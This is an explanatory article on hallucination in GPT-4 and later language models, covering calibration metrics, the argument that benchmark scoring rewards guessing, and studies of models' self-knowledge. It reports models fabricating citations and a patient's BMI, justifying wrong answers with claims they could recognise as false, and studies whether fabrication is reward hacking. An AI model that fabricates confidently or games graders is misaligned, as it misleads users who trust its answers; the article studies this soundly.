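# Hallucination in GPT-4 and later models, and whether models know their own weaknesses

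## What was found in GPT-4, and how confidence is measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which are programs that write by predicting text one piece at a time. A hallucination is false or unsupported content that a model presents as fact, such as a wrong birthday or a reference to an article that nobody wrote.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was clearly more accurate than earlier models but still made things up. OpenAI also published measurements of how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy, which developers rarely do now. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no such measurements. They describe the review as illustrative and say they may have missed isolated cases.

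### How a model is made and what counts as hallucination

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document for the model, outlines the two stages in which OpenAI trains its GPT models. In the first stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text from the internet. The text varies in quality, and OpenAI's *GPT-4*, the launch post of March 2023, says it includes wrong solutions to math problems and self-contradictory statements. Pre-training produces the base model, which can continue from a question in many ways, only one of which is a helpful answer.

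Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. For GPT-4 this mostly meant reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Contractors wrote examples of good replies, which the model learned to imitate, and then ranked several replies to the same prompt from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a separate reward model to predict which reply a person would prefer, and then trained GPT-4 to produce replies that the reward model rated more highly. Raters can only prefer a true answer to a false one when they can tell which is true, so this training presumably reduces the errors people notice more than those they miss.

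The system card separates two kinds of hallucination. An open-domain hallucination is a false claim about the world. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example from a different model, DeepSeek-V3. They asked it for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave dates in July, June and January, but Kalai was born in autumn.

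A closed-domain hallucination is information the model adds that is not in the text it was told to rely on. OpenAI's example is an article summary that includes information not in the article. By this definition, the added information counts as a hallucination even if it is true. A reader can catch it by checking the article alone, whereas catching an open-domain error takes outside knowledge.

OpenAI trained GPT-4 against open-domain and closed-domain hallucinations separately. For open-domain errors, it collected ChatGPT replies that users had flagged as untrue and used them, with further labelled comparisons, to train the reward model. For closed-domain errors, it had GPT-4 answer a prompt, list the hallucinations in its own answer, rewrite the answer without them and then check the rewrite, for up to five rounds. OpenAI added the pairs of original and rewritten answers to the reward model's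 training data. This method can work only if GPT-4 can find, when asked separately, at least some of the errors it has just made.

### What OpenAI reported

On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 at avoiding open-domain hallucinations and 29 points higher at avoiding closed-domain ones. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) breaks the 19-point gain down into nine categories, including history, science, code and business, and reports significant gains in all of them. OpenAI designed the questions to trip models up and counted an answer as accurate when it agreed with an ideal human response.

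The launch post gives the gain on these factuality tests as "40% higher", which is almost certainly the same 19-point gain expressed as a relative improvement. The two figures agree if GPT-3.5 scored about 47.5% and GPT-4 about 66.5%, since 66.5 is 19 points more than 47.5 and also 1.4 times as much. The phrase "40% more likely to produce factual responses" on OpenAI's product page, *GPT-4* (2023), supports this reading. On these numbers, GPT-4 still got about a third of the questions wrong. The questions were deliberately hard, so this rate is a poor guide to how often the model erred in everyday use.

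The size of the gains calls for some caution because the tests were OpenAI's own. GPT-4 did part of the grading on the closed-domain tests, alongside human graders. The open-domain tests used real-world output that people had flagged as untrue, the same sort of material OpenAI had used in training.

OpenAI also used a public benchmark, TruthfulQA, which sets true statements against false ones that sound right. The base model did only slightly better on it than GPT-3.5, and most of the improvement came with post-training. The system card puts accuracy at around 60%, against 30% for an earlier version. (OpenAI did not check whether TruthfulQA questions had leaked into the post-training data.)

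One item that GPT-4 got wrong describes an American guitarist and rock singer, the son of an actor, who released many songs and toured with his band. His first name is Elvis, and the task is to choose his last name. GPT-4 chose Presley, but the right answer is Perkins, because Presley's father was not an actor. The error is plausible because every other clue fits Presley, and a person reading quickly would probably make the same mistake. GPT-4 picked this answer from a list rather than inventing it.

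OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 could be "confidently wrong in its predictions", and that it did not double-check its work where it was likely to make mistakes. The system card added that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users learn to trust the models.

### What others found

Two studies of made-up references also found a large improvement that fell well short of eliminating the problem. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write 42 short literature reviews, on subjects such as the purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit, and then searched for all 636 works cited. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18%. GPT-4 cited nearly twice as many works, though, so the number of invented ones fell less steeply, from 121 to 74.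 GPT-4 did no better on book chapters, where 70% of each model's citations were fake, though the counts were small. The fakes were hard to spot by eye because nearly all the invented articles named a real journal.

*Accuracy of Chatbots in Citing Journal Articles*, published a month earlier, reports that 98.1% of the journal articles cited by GPT-3.5 were fake, against 20.6% for GPT-4. Walters and Wilder's figures for journal articles alone were 73% and 18%, so the two studies differ mainly on GPT-3.5. The choice of topics may explain part of the difference, as narrower topics tended to produce more fake articles.

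*Benefits, Limits, and Risks of GPT-4 as an AI Chatbot for Medicine* (Lee, Bubeck and Petro, 2023) describes a closed-domain error in a doctor's note. A prerelease version of GPT-4 wrote the note from the transcript of a consultation with a 20-year-old runner who had an eating disorder, and gave her body mass index (BMI) as 14.8. The clinician had weighed her, but nobody in the transcript says what she weighed, so GPT-4 made the number up.

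In a separate session, the researchers asked GPT-4 to find facts in the note that did not appear in the transcript, and it listed the BMI first. Lee and colleagues treat this as a success and recommend building such checks into medical uses. It was at best a partial success, because GPT-4 assumed that the clinician had measured or estimated the figure. When the clinician then supplied a weight of 87 pounds and a height of 5 feet 5 inches, the revised note kept the invented BMI of 14.8 and stated that it came from these measurements, which actually give about 14.5. The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in March 2023 no longer made the original error on the same prompt. This account comes from Microsoft Research, which had been studying the model together with its developer, OpenAI.

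Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested for this pattern deliberately in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, and their results are probably the best outside evidence on GPT-4's failure to double-check. They wrote 1,500 yes/no questions of three types: whether a number is prime, whether a US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. They chose questions that, they argue, a model cannot answer correctly in a single step. GPT-4 still began with "Yes" or "No" about 96% of the time, and then had to justify that answer. For example, it said that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. When the researchers asked separately, it said that 13 is not a factor of 9677. Across the three sets, GPT-4 recognised 87% of its own false claims when asked about them separately.

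GPT-4's accuracy on these questions was only 16.6%, below the 39.9% of the older ChatGPT model. This comparison is less informative than it seems, because the right answer was always "Yes" for the primes and "No" for the senators and flights, so a model that tends to give the opposite answer scores very low. When the researchers added an instruction to think step by step, the senator errors disappeared, and the error rate fell to 10% or less on the primes and 30% or less on the flights. Much of what looked like missing knowledge therefore came from answering before working through the question. In about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 still answered wrongly, it supported its answer with claims it could recognise as false.

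Hallucinations have become less common since then, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an international expert report.

### Putting a number on confidence

Calling a model confidently wrong presupposes some measure of its confidence. Two are in common use.

The first is the answer probability. Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer:

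$$P(\text{answer}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the answer, and *p<sub>1</sub>*, *p<sub>2</sub>* and so on are their probabilities, each given the question and the tokens already written. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36. Length alone lowers an answer's probability, so researchers often take the *T*-th root, which here gives 0.71. The method is easy to apply to multiple-choice tests, where researchers can read off the probabilities of the letters A to D. It is harder to apply to free text, because the same correct answer can be worded in many ways, each with its own small share of the probability. The probability of a particular sentence is therefore a poor guide to whether its claim is true.

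The other measure is stated confidence, which is what the model writes about its own certainty, either as a number ("I am 80% sure") or in words. Anyone can ask for it on almost any task. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Chatbot users normally see only the text, so they have to rely on stated confidence.

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, 70% of them are right. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared the probabilities that models gave their chosen answers with their accuracy on US medical licensing questions. Where GPT-4's average probability was 96%, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability. These results cover only multiple-choice questions. OpenAI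 also found that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after post-training than the base model.

The usual summary number is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bands by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in the band:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

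Here *N* is the number of answers and *B<sub>m</sub>* is the set of answers in band *m*. Zero is perfect.

In practice, it also matters a great deal whether a model's confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong, which calibration does not measure. The usual measure of this ranking ability is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains the AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

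A model can have one of these properties without the other, as two hypothetical models show. Model X gives every answer a confidence of 70% and is right 70% of the time. Model Y is right half the time, and gives a confidence of 95% when it is right and 90% when it is wrong.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 50% |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.475 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 |
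| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.21 | 0.406 |

Model X is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Every comparison between a right answer's confidence and a wrong answer's is a tie, which counts as half a win, so its AUROC is 0.5. *CALIBER* (2026) warns that a model can look well calibrated this way, by giving its average accuracy as its confidence on every question, even though that confidence carries no information about which answers are wrong.

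Model Y ranks its answers perfectly, since each right answer has a higher confidence than any wrong one, but its calibration is very poor. In the 95% band it is always right, a gap of 0.05 between confidence and accuracy, and in the 90% band it is always wrong, a gap of 0.90. Each band holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.475. The ECE also depends on where the bands are drawn. If 90% and 95% fall into the same band, the same answers have an average confidence of 0.925 and an accuracy of 0.5, so the ECE drops to 0.425.

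The last row of the table is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

For Model X this is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. For Model Y it is 0.5 × 0.05² + 0.5 × 0.90², or about 0.406, which is worse than the 0.25 a model would score by saying 50% every time. The Brier score is useful because a model scores best by reporting its actual chance of being right. If Model X claimed 90% instead of 70% on every answer, its score would worsen from 0.21 to 0.25, and no other constant figure would do better than 70%. The drawback is that a poor score may come from low accuracy, bad calibration or weak ranking, and you can't tell which from the score alone.

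Which model is more useful depends on whether one has a record of its past answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider ranking less useful than calibration once a model is in use, and they are clearly right in the case of someone who sees a single "90%" from Model Y and believes it. But a developer with a record of Model Y's past answers could learn that 95% means "right" and 90% means "wrong", and could then detect every error. A record of Model X's answers, however long, would not make this possible.

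Ranking ability also matters for abstention (declining to answer or saying "I don't know"). Answering only above 92% confidence would remove all of Model Y's mistakes, but any such rule would let through either all of Model X's answers or none. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post that shares its title with the paper by Kalai and colleagues, gives real figures from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong. The older o4-mini abstained on 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The older model got slightly more of all the questions right, but of the questions each model attempted, the newer one got 46% right and the older one 24%. If the two models know about the same amount, the newer one must have abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong.

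Researchers who accept these measurements still disagree about what explains them. Kalai and colleagues argue that models make things up because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. A second view, summed up in the title *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, is that models have usable information about which of their answers are sound but often fail to express it. A third, put bluntly in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), is that a stated confidence is just more generated text, from a model that has learned how people talk about being sure but not how often they turn out to be right.

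## The view that models make things up because guessing is rewarded

The fullest statement of this view is the September 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, is at Georgia Tech. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) added an experiment and published a revised version in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They argue that pre-training makes some false statements almost unavoidable in a base model, even if every sentence in its training data is true. Post-training could remove most of these errors, they say, but developers judge their models by tests on which guessing can raise a score and never lower it, so the models keep guessing.

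### How pre-training produces errors

Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model will make errors if it does well at what pre-training optimises, which is matching the probabilities of text in the training data. Their proof compares the task of writing valid statements with the task of recognising them. A model could avoid stating falsehoods by answering "I don't know" to everything, or by only repeating sentences from an error-free training set, but it would then match those probabilities badly.

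All plausible texts of some kind, such as statements of people's birthdays, fall into a set *V* of valid texts and a set *E* of errors. The source of the training data is assumed to contain no errors. The task in a test called Is-It-Valid is to label each item as valid or invalid. Half of the items are valid texts, each appearing as often as it does in the source, and half are picked at random from *E*. Any language model can serve as a classifier because it assigns a probability to every text. The classifier labels a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors, and invalid otherwise.

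The theorem ties the results of this test to the errors the model makes when it writes:

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

- err is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- err<sub>iiv</sub> is the misclassification rate, the share of Is-It-Valid items that the classifier labels wrongly.
- |*V*|/|*E*| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
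- *δ* measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model generates texts above the threshold and how often those texts occur in the source.

The factor of two comes from how the test is built. If the model gives a false text a probability above 1/|*E*|, the classifier wrongly accepts it. That text makes up only 1/(2|*E*|) of the test, so the model generates it at least twice as often as it appears there. The classifier can also wrongly reject valid texts that the model has given too little probability. A calibrated model still has to generate texts below the threshold about as often as they occur in the source. Valid texts account for little of that probability, because there are few of them and each gets at most 1/|*E*|, so most of it goes to errors.

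Suppose, for example, that a person's birthday is in the source but not in the sample the model was trained on. The model has no information about the date, so it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and each date's probability is just below it. The classifier therefore rejects every date, which is correct for the false half of the test and wrong for the valid half, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. No date is above the threshold, so *δ* is 0. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The actual rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

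A model that answered "I don't know" would make no errors here. This is consistent with the theorem, because the model would put all its probability on a reply that never appears after this question in the source, so *δ* would be 1 and the lower bound would be negative.

Everything therefore depends on whether *δ* is small, and pre-training tends to make it so. The usual objective is the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log *p* over the training texts, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each text. Suppose that texts above the threshold make up 70% of the source but only 60% of what the model generates. Scaling up the probabilities of all these texts a little, and scaling the rest down to compensate, would lower the loss, so training pushes the model in that direction. The slope of the loss under this rescaling is exactly *δ* in size:

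$$\delta = \left|\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}_s)\right|_{s=1}$$

Here *s* is the scaling factor and 𝓛(*p̂<sub>s</sub>*) is the loss of the rescaled model. At a minimum of the loss the slope is zero, so *δ* is zero too. The argument assumes only that the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment. The result is a weak form of calibration, at one threshold, which is possible even when a model has no information about the answer, as the birthday example shows. As evidence, Kalai and colleagues cite GPT-4's base model, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

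None of this depends on a particular architecture or on models writing one word at a time. Errors in the training data would only add to the models' mistakes.

The theorem also helps explain why base models rarely misspell words but often invent dates. Spelling follows patterns, so a good model can tell valid spellings from invalid ones. Letter counting has a pattern too, but some models represent it badly. When asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 each time. It receives the word as tokens such as D/EEP/SEE/K, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. Birthdays have no pattern to learn, so a model has to guess any it didn't learn from its training data.

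### Facts that appear only once

One can estimate the error rate for facts of this last kind from the training data alone. The singleton rate is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

The errors fall on facts the model never saw, since it could memorise all the facts it did see, even those it saw only once. Those singletons can be used to estimate how many facts are missing, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. A private person's birthday may be a singleton, appearing only in an obituary, while Einstein's appears in many places. If many of the birthdays in a sample appear only once, there are probably many more that don't appear at all, but if nearly all of them appear several times, the sample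 probably includes most of the birthdays there are.

The exact statement, which holds with at least 99% probability, has some correction terms:

$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; \mathrm{sr} \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

Here sr is the singleton rate, *N* is the number of training examples, and min |*E<sub>c</sub>*| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The term with *N* is about 0.12 for a million examples, which would cancel more than half of a 20% singleton rate, but only about 0.005 for a billion. "At least 20%" is therefore a fair summary only for very large collections of facts. The paper also proves that a calibrated model can get its error rate down to roughly the singleton rate, so nobody could raise the bound by much.

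Capital cities appear over and over in training data, and models rarely get them wrong, as the rule predicts. Made-up references fit the rule badly, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge in the *Nature* version. Researchers publicise their work, so most titles appear in several places and the singleton rate should be low, yet fake references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues reply that the singleton rate sets only a minimum error rate, and that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of titles. This is reasonable, but it means the singleton rate probably explains little of the 18% of GPT-4's references that Walters and Wilder found were invented. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) develops a rival mathematical account based on limited storage, and that kind of explanation may suit references better.

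### Why guessing pays

During post-training, developers can teach a model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the field's main tests discourage them from doing so.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being right on each of 1,000 questions. Guessing earns about 100 points and produces about 900 false statements, which lose no points, while answering "I don't know" every time earns 0. Even guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that under right-or-wrong scoring, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model's beliefs about the answer. Tools such as web search don't change this, because guessing still has a higher expected score whenever the search fails.

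"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten benchmarks that feature in prominent leaderboards or serve as leaderboards themselves, including GPQA (graduate-level science), SWE-bench (software repair) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine of them score answers as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its grading instructions put a reply that does not help the user at 3 or 4 and a fair reply with some hallucinations at 5 or 6, so it too may reward guessing over abstaining. Ten is a small sample, and one of the leaderboards belongs to a larger project that does include tests on which "I don't know" can be the right answer. But developers quote many of the same ten when they release a model, so these scores probably matter most to them.

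For the *Nature* version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues repeated OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison of the older o4-mini with a small GPT-5 model. They also tried telling both models to make their best guess because only correct answers would earn credit.

| SimpleQA, 4,326 questions | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
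| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When both models are told to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate than o4-mini. Its lower accuracy when given the question alone therefore came from abstaining, not from knowing less. The instruction to guess raised the share of questions GPT-5-mini answered by about 62 percentage points, but raised its accuracy by only 5.8 points. Roughly 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction. The extra answers were thus very nearly the 10% guesses in the example above, which the usual scoring rewards a model for making.

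### The proposed scoring rule

The authors' remedy is to charge for wrong answers and to state the charge in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose chance of being right is *c* can then expect

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. At *t* = 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper gives 2, which is a slip.) With 60% confidence the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. With 80% it is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it should answer. At *t* = 0.5 the penalty is only 1 point, and 60% confidence is enough to make an answer worthwhile. At *t* = 0.9 the penalty is 9. Setting *t* to 0 brings back ordinary scoring.

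Some school exams have penalized wrong answers for years. Kalai and colleagues add that the confidence threshold *t* should be written into the question, so that a model can guess freely when guessing is harmless and abstain otherwise. They also want established benchmarks such as SWE-bench to adopt the rule, because a separate hallucination test has little influence next to the many that reward guessing. Evaluators can vary *t* and check whether the model abstains when it should, a property Kalai and colleagues call behavioral calibration. The model doesn't have to state its confidence as a number.

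The *Nature* version tests whether such scoring would favour a method that reduces hallucination. Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Their method has a model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, it lowered the accuracy of all four models, GPT-5's from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated a penalty of 1 point, the method raised all four scores, GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30.

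The experiment supports penalizing wrong answers more clearly than it supports telling models about the penalty. With a penalty of 1 that the models were not told about, the method also helped all four, and GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the rule was meant to stop the method from hurting accuracy when there is no penalty. It did, but in that case the authors changed the method so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. Stating the penalty did have its own effect, since GPT-5 scored 0.18 without the method when told about the penalty and 0.05 when not told. The models still guessed too much, as all four scored below zero without the method at penalties of 3 and 9 and would each have done better by never answering.

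### How far this explains assistants

The theorem is about base models, but people mostly use assistants. Kalai and colleagues state in a heading that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, and Vempala said in a talk on this work that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. The theorem can explain where the errors come from, but the claim about why they persist rests on the argument about incentives. That argument shows that guessing raises scores, but not that the pursuit of scores made any particular model guess.

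The best direct test so far gave a mixed result. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) registered predictions in advance, then put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models from different stages of training. Citation fabrication rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after post-training. Asking for citations raised it sharply in the post-trained models but not in the base models. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that fake citations are only left over from pre-training, but the post-trained models also cited more, which may account for part of the gap.

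Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on the visible features of citations, without any information on whether the sources existed. It preferred the post-trained output 86% of the time, mainly because that output had more citations. A grader who doesn't check sources would therefore reward adding citations, even fabricated ones. But the incentive account also predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and this did not happen. Naboulsi concludes that the account is possible but unproven, since the models may have been following an instruction to supply citations. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training and seeing whether fabrication changes with it. Some researchers have begun to train models with rewards that penalise misplaced confidence, which is closer to such a test than any change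 to a leaderboard.

It's also unclear how much a change to leaderboards would affect training. OpenAI grants in its post on the work by Kalai and colleagues that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The claim is that developers choose data, architectures and training methods by their effect on the scores, so the scores shape the model indirectly. That seems likely, but RLHF can reward guessing too. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate replies often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A reward model trained on their ratings would favour confident guesses even if every benchmark changed its scoring rules.

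Companies may not want the new rules either. *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an Algorithmic Bridge commentary largely sympathetic to the paper, raises the question of why competing firms would adopt scoring that draws attention to their products' flaws. There are some signs that they might. Kalai and colleagues note that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a "net score" that subtracts a point for each wrong answer, and the factual benchmark AA-Omniscience also penalises wrong answers. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini, which abstains on more than half of SimpleQA, while the main leaderboards still gave no credit for abstaining. Accuracy scoring made the model look worse than its predecessor, but evidently did not prevent its release.

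A further objection is that a model can abstain only when it has some sign that it might be wrong. The Algorithmic Bridge gives the example of an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon who receives his son says "he is my son". The surgeon is the boy's mother. If the mother dies instead, the surgeon can be the father, but models have answered that the surgeon is the boy's other mother, apparently because the wording is so close to the version they have seen many times. Kalai and colleagues list unfamiliar questions among the causes of error but do not say how a penalty would help with them. A penalty would not help if the model is confident in the familiar answer, as GPT-4 may have been when it chose Presley over Perkins.

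### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Several papers claim to prove that no amount of better training could eliminate hallucination. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines hallucination as any mismatch between a model's output and a function that gives the true answer to every question. It uses results from learning theory to show that no model can learn every computable function, so any model used as a general problem solver will sometimes be wrong.

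The key step is a diagonal argument. If all possible models and all questions are numbered, the truth can be defined so that the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's output, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's output, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. The proof doesn't establish that such questions are common, or that anyone would ask them. Suzuki, He and colleagues reply in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) that this kind of inevitability cannot explain the problems people have with models in practice, and they seem right.

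Whether "I don't know" counts as a hallucination depends on the definition. It presumably does if a hallucination is any mismatch with the true answer, but not under the more usual definition, which is false content presented as fact.

Kalai and Vempala showed in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024) that a calibrated model must hallucinate about arbitrary facts whose truth it can't determine from its training data, regardless of its architecture or the quality of the data. The 2025 paper extends this result to include questions and abstentions. *Innovation* (2026) looks for the simplest condition that forces hallucination in the same framework.

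Kalai and Vempala, who proved that calibrated models must hallucinate, now argue with colleagues that hallucination is avoidable. The two positions are consistent because an assistant does not have to be calibrated in the sense the proof requires. Their example is a program with a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but its miscalibration, *δ*, is large because it says "I don't know" far more often than the source text does. This kind of calibration has little to do with whether a model states its confidence honestly. A model that often abstains could still be right about 80% of the time when it says it is 80% sure, so the theorem does not rule out a model that states its confidence honestly and avoids hallucination.

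Hallucination is therefore not inevitable, because a model can abstain, but abstaining is of little use unless the model also keeps most of its right answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of questions wrong. Its AUROC, a measure of how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, is 0.71, near the low end of the 0.70 to 0.85 range the paper reports from published work on factual questions. To reduce its error rate to 5% by abstaining on its least confident answers, the model has to withhold 52% of its right answers. At an AUROC of 0.85 it still loses about 28%, and the loss becomes negligible only at 0.95 or above. Better incentives would encourage a model to use whatever ability it has to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, but would not necessarily improve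 that ability.

Kalai and colleagues are more hopeful, and argue that it can be easier for a model to recognize when it can't answer than to answer correctly. A small model that can't understand any Māori can respond "I don't know" to a question in Māori, but a model that understands a little has to estimate whether its answer is likely to be right. Real models are mostly in the second position because they have some information about almost everything.

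Users may well dislike a model that declines this often. Yona and colleagues think developers are often unwilling to lose those answers, which would explain why most leading models answer nearly everything. The scoring proposal addresses this by letting the threshold vary with the stakes, so that a model would be more careful about an elevator's load limit than about the meaning of an acronym. But Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, so in ordinary use the model would have to judge the stakes itself. Yona and colleagues would rather have the model give its doubtful answers and say that they are doubtful, so that users still get the ones that are right. Kalai and colleagues also want benchmarks to handle phrases such as "I would guess", but their current rule scores an answer as right or wrong however the model hedges it.

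## The view that models hold usable information about what they know

Rewarding a model for abstaining works only if the model has some signal of which answers are likely to be wrong. Many researchers argue that models often have this signal, even when nothing in their answers shows it. If the researchers are right, developers could read it to flag many errors without teaching the model new facts.

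### Asking a model about its own answers

Much of the later work builds on experiments that Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They mostly studied base models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

The largest models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, much as OpenAI later found for GPT-4's base model. Kadavath and colleagues therefore posed self-assessment as a multiple-choice question. The model first answers a question freely. The researchers then show it the question with its answer, ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and record the probability it gives to "(A)", which they call P(True).

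"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested whether models can judge their own answers on trivia, arithmetic, math word problems, short programs and passages with the last word missing. Models estimated P(True), the probability that an answer they had given was correct. When the largest model gave one of its answers a P(True) above 50%, that answer was far more likely to be right than its answers in general. The benefit grew with model size, which suggests that as models got larger, they improved faster at checking answers than at producing them.

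Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Giving the model up to 20 examples of the task improved calibration considerably but the AUROC much less. Apparently, the model could already rank its answers about as well without the examples, which mostly helped it use the scale.

Showing the model five of its own attempts at a question before asking whether one of them was correct also improved results on all the short-answer tasks, but made less difference for programs and math solutions. A model asked whether James Monroe was the third US president, for instance, might see that it had answered "Thomas Jefferson" twice.

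### Predicting success before answering

The second test checks whether a model can tell, before proposing any answer, that it will get a question right. Kadavath and colleagues call the model's estimate of this probability P(IK), for "I know". They had each model answer every question in a trivia set 30 times. They then added an extra output to the model and trained the whole model to predict the share of right answers from the question alone. If 20 of the 30 answers were right, the target for that question was two thirds.

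On new trivia questions the largest model's predictions were well calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.864. They transferred unevenly to other kinds of question:

| AUROC of P(IK), largest model | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Python programs | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Missing last word (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Math word problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

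The four training tasks were the first four in the table, so the math word problems were new to the model in both cases. Training on more tasks still helped with them, though less than with the programs and the missing words, which were among those four.

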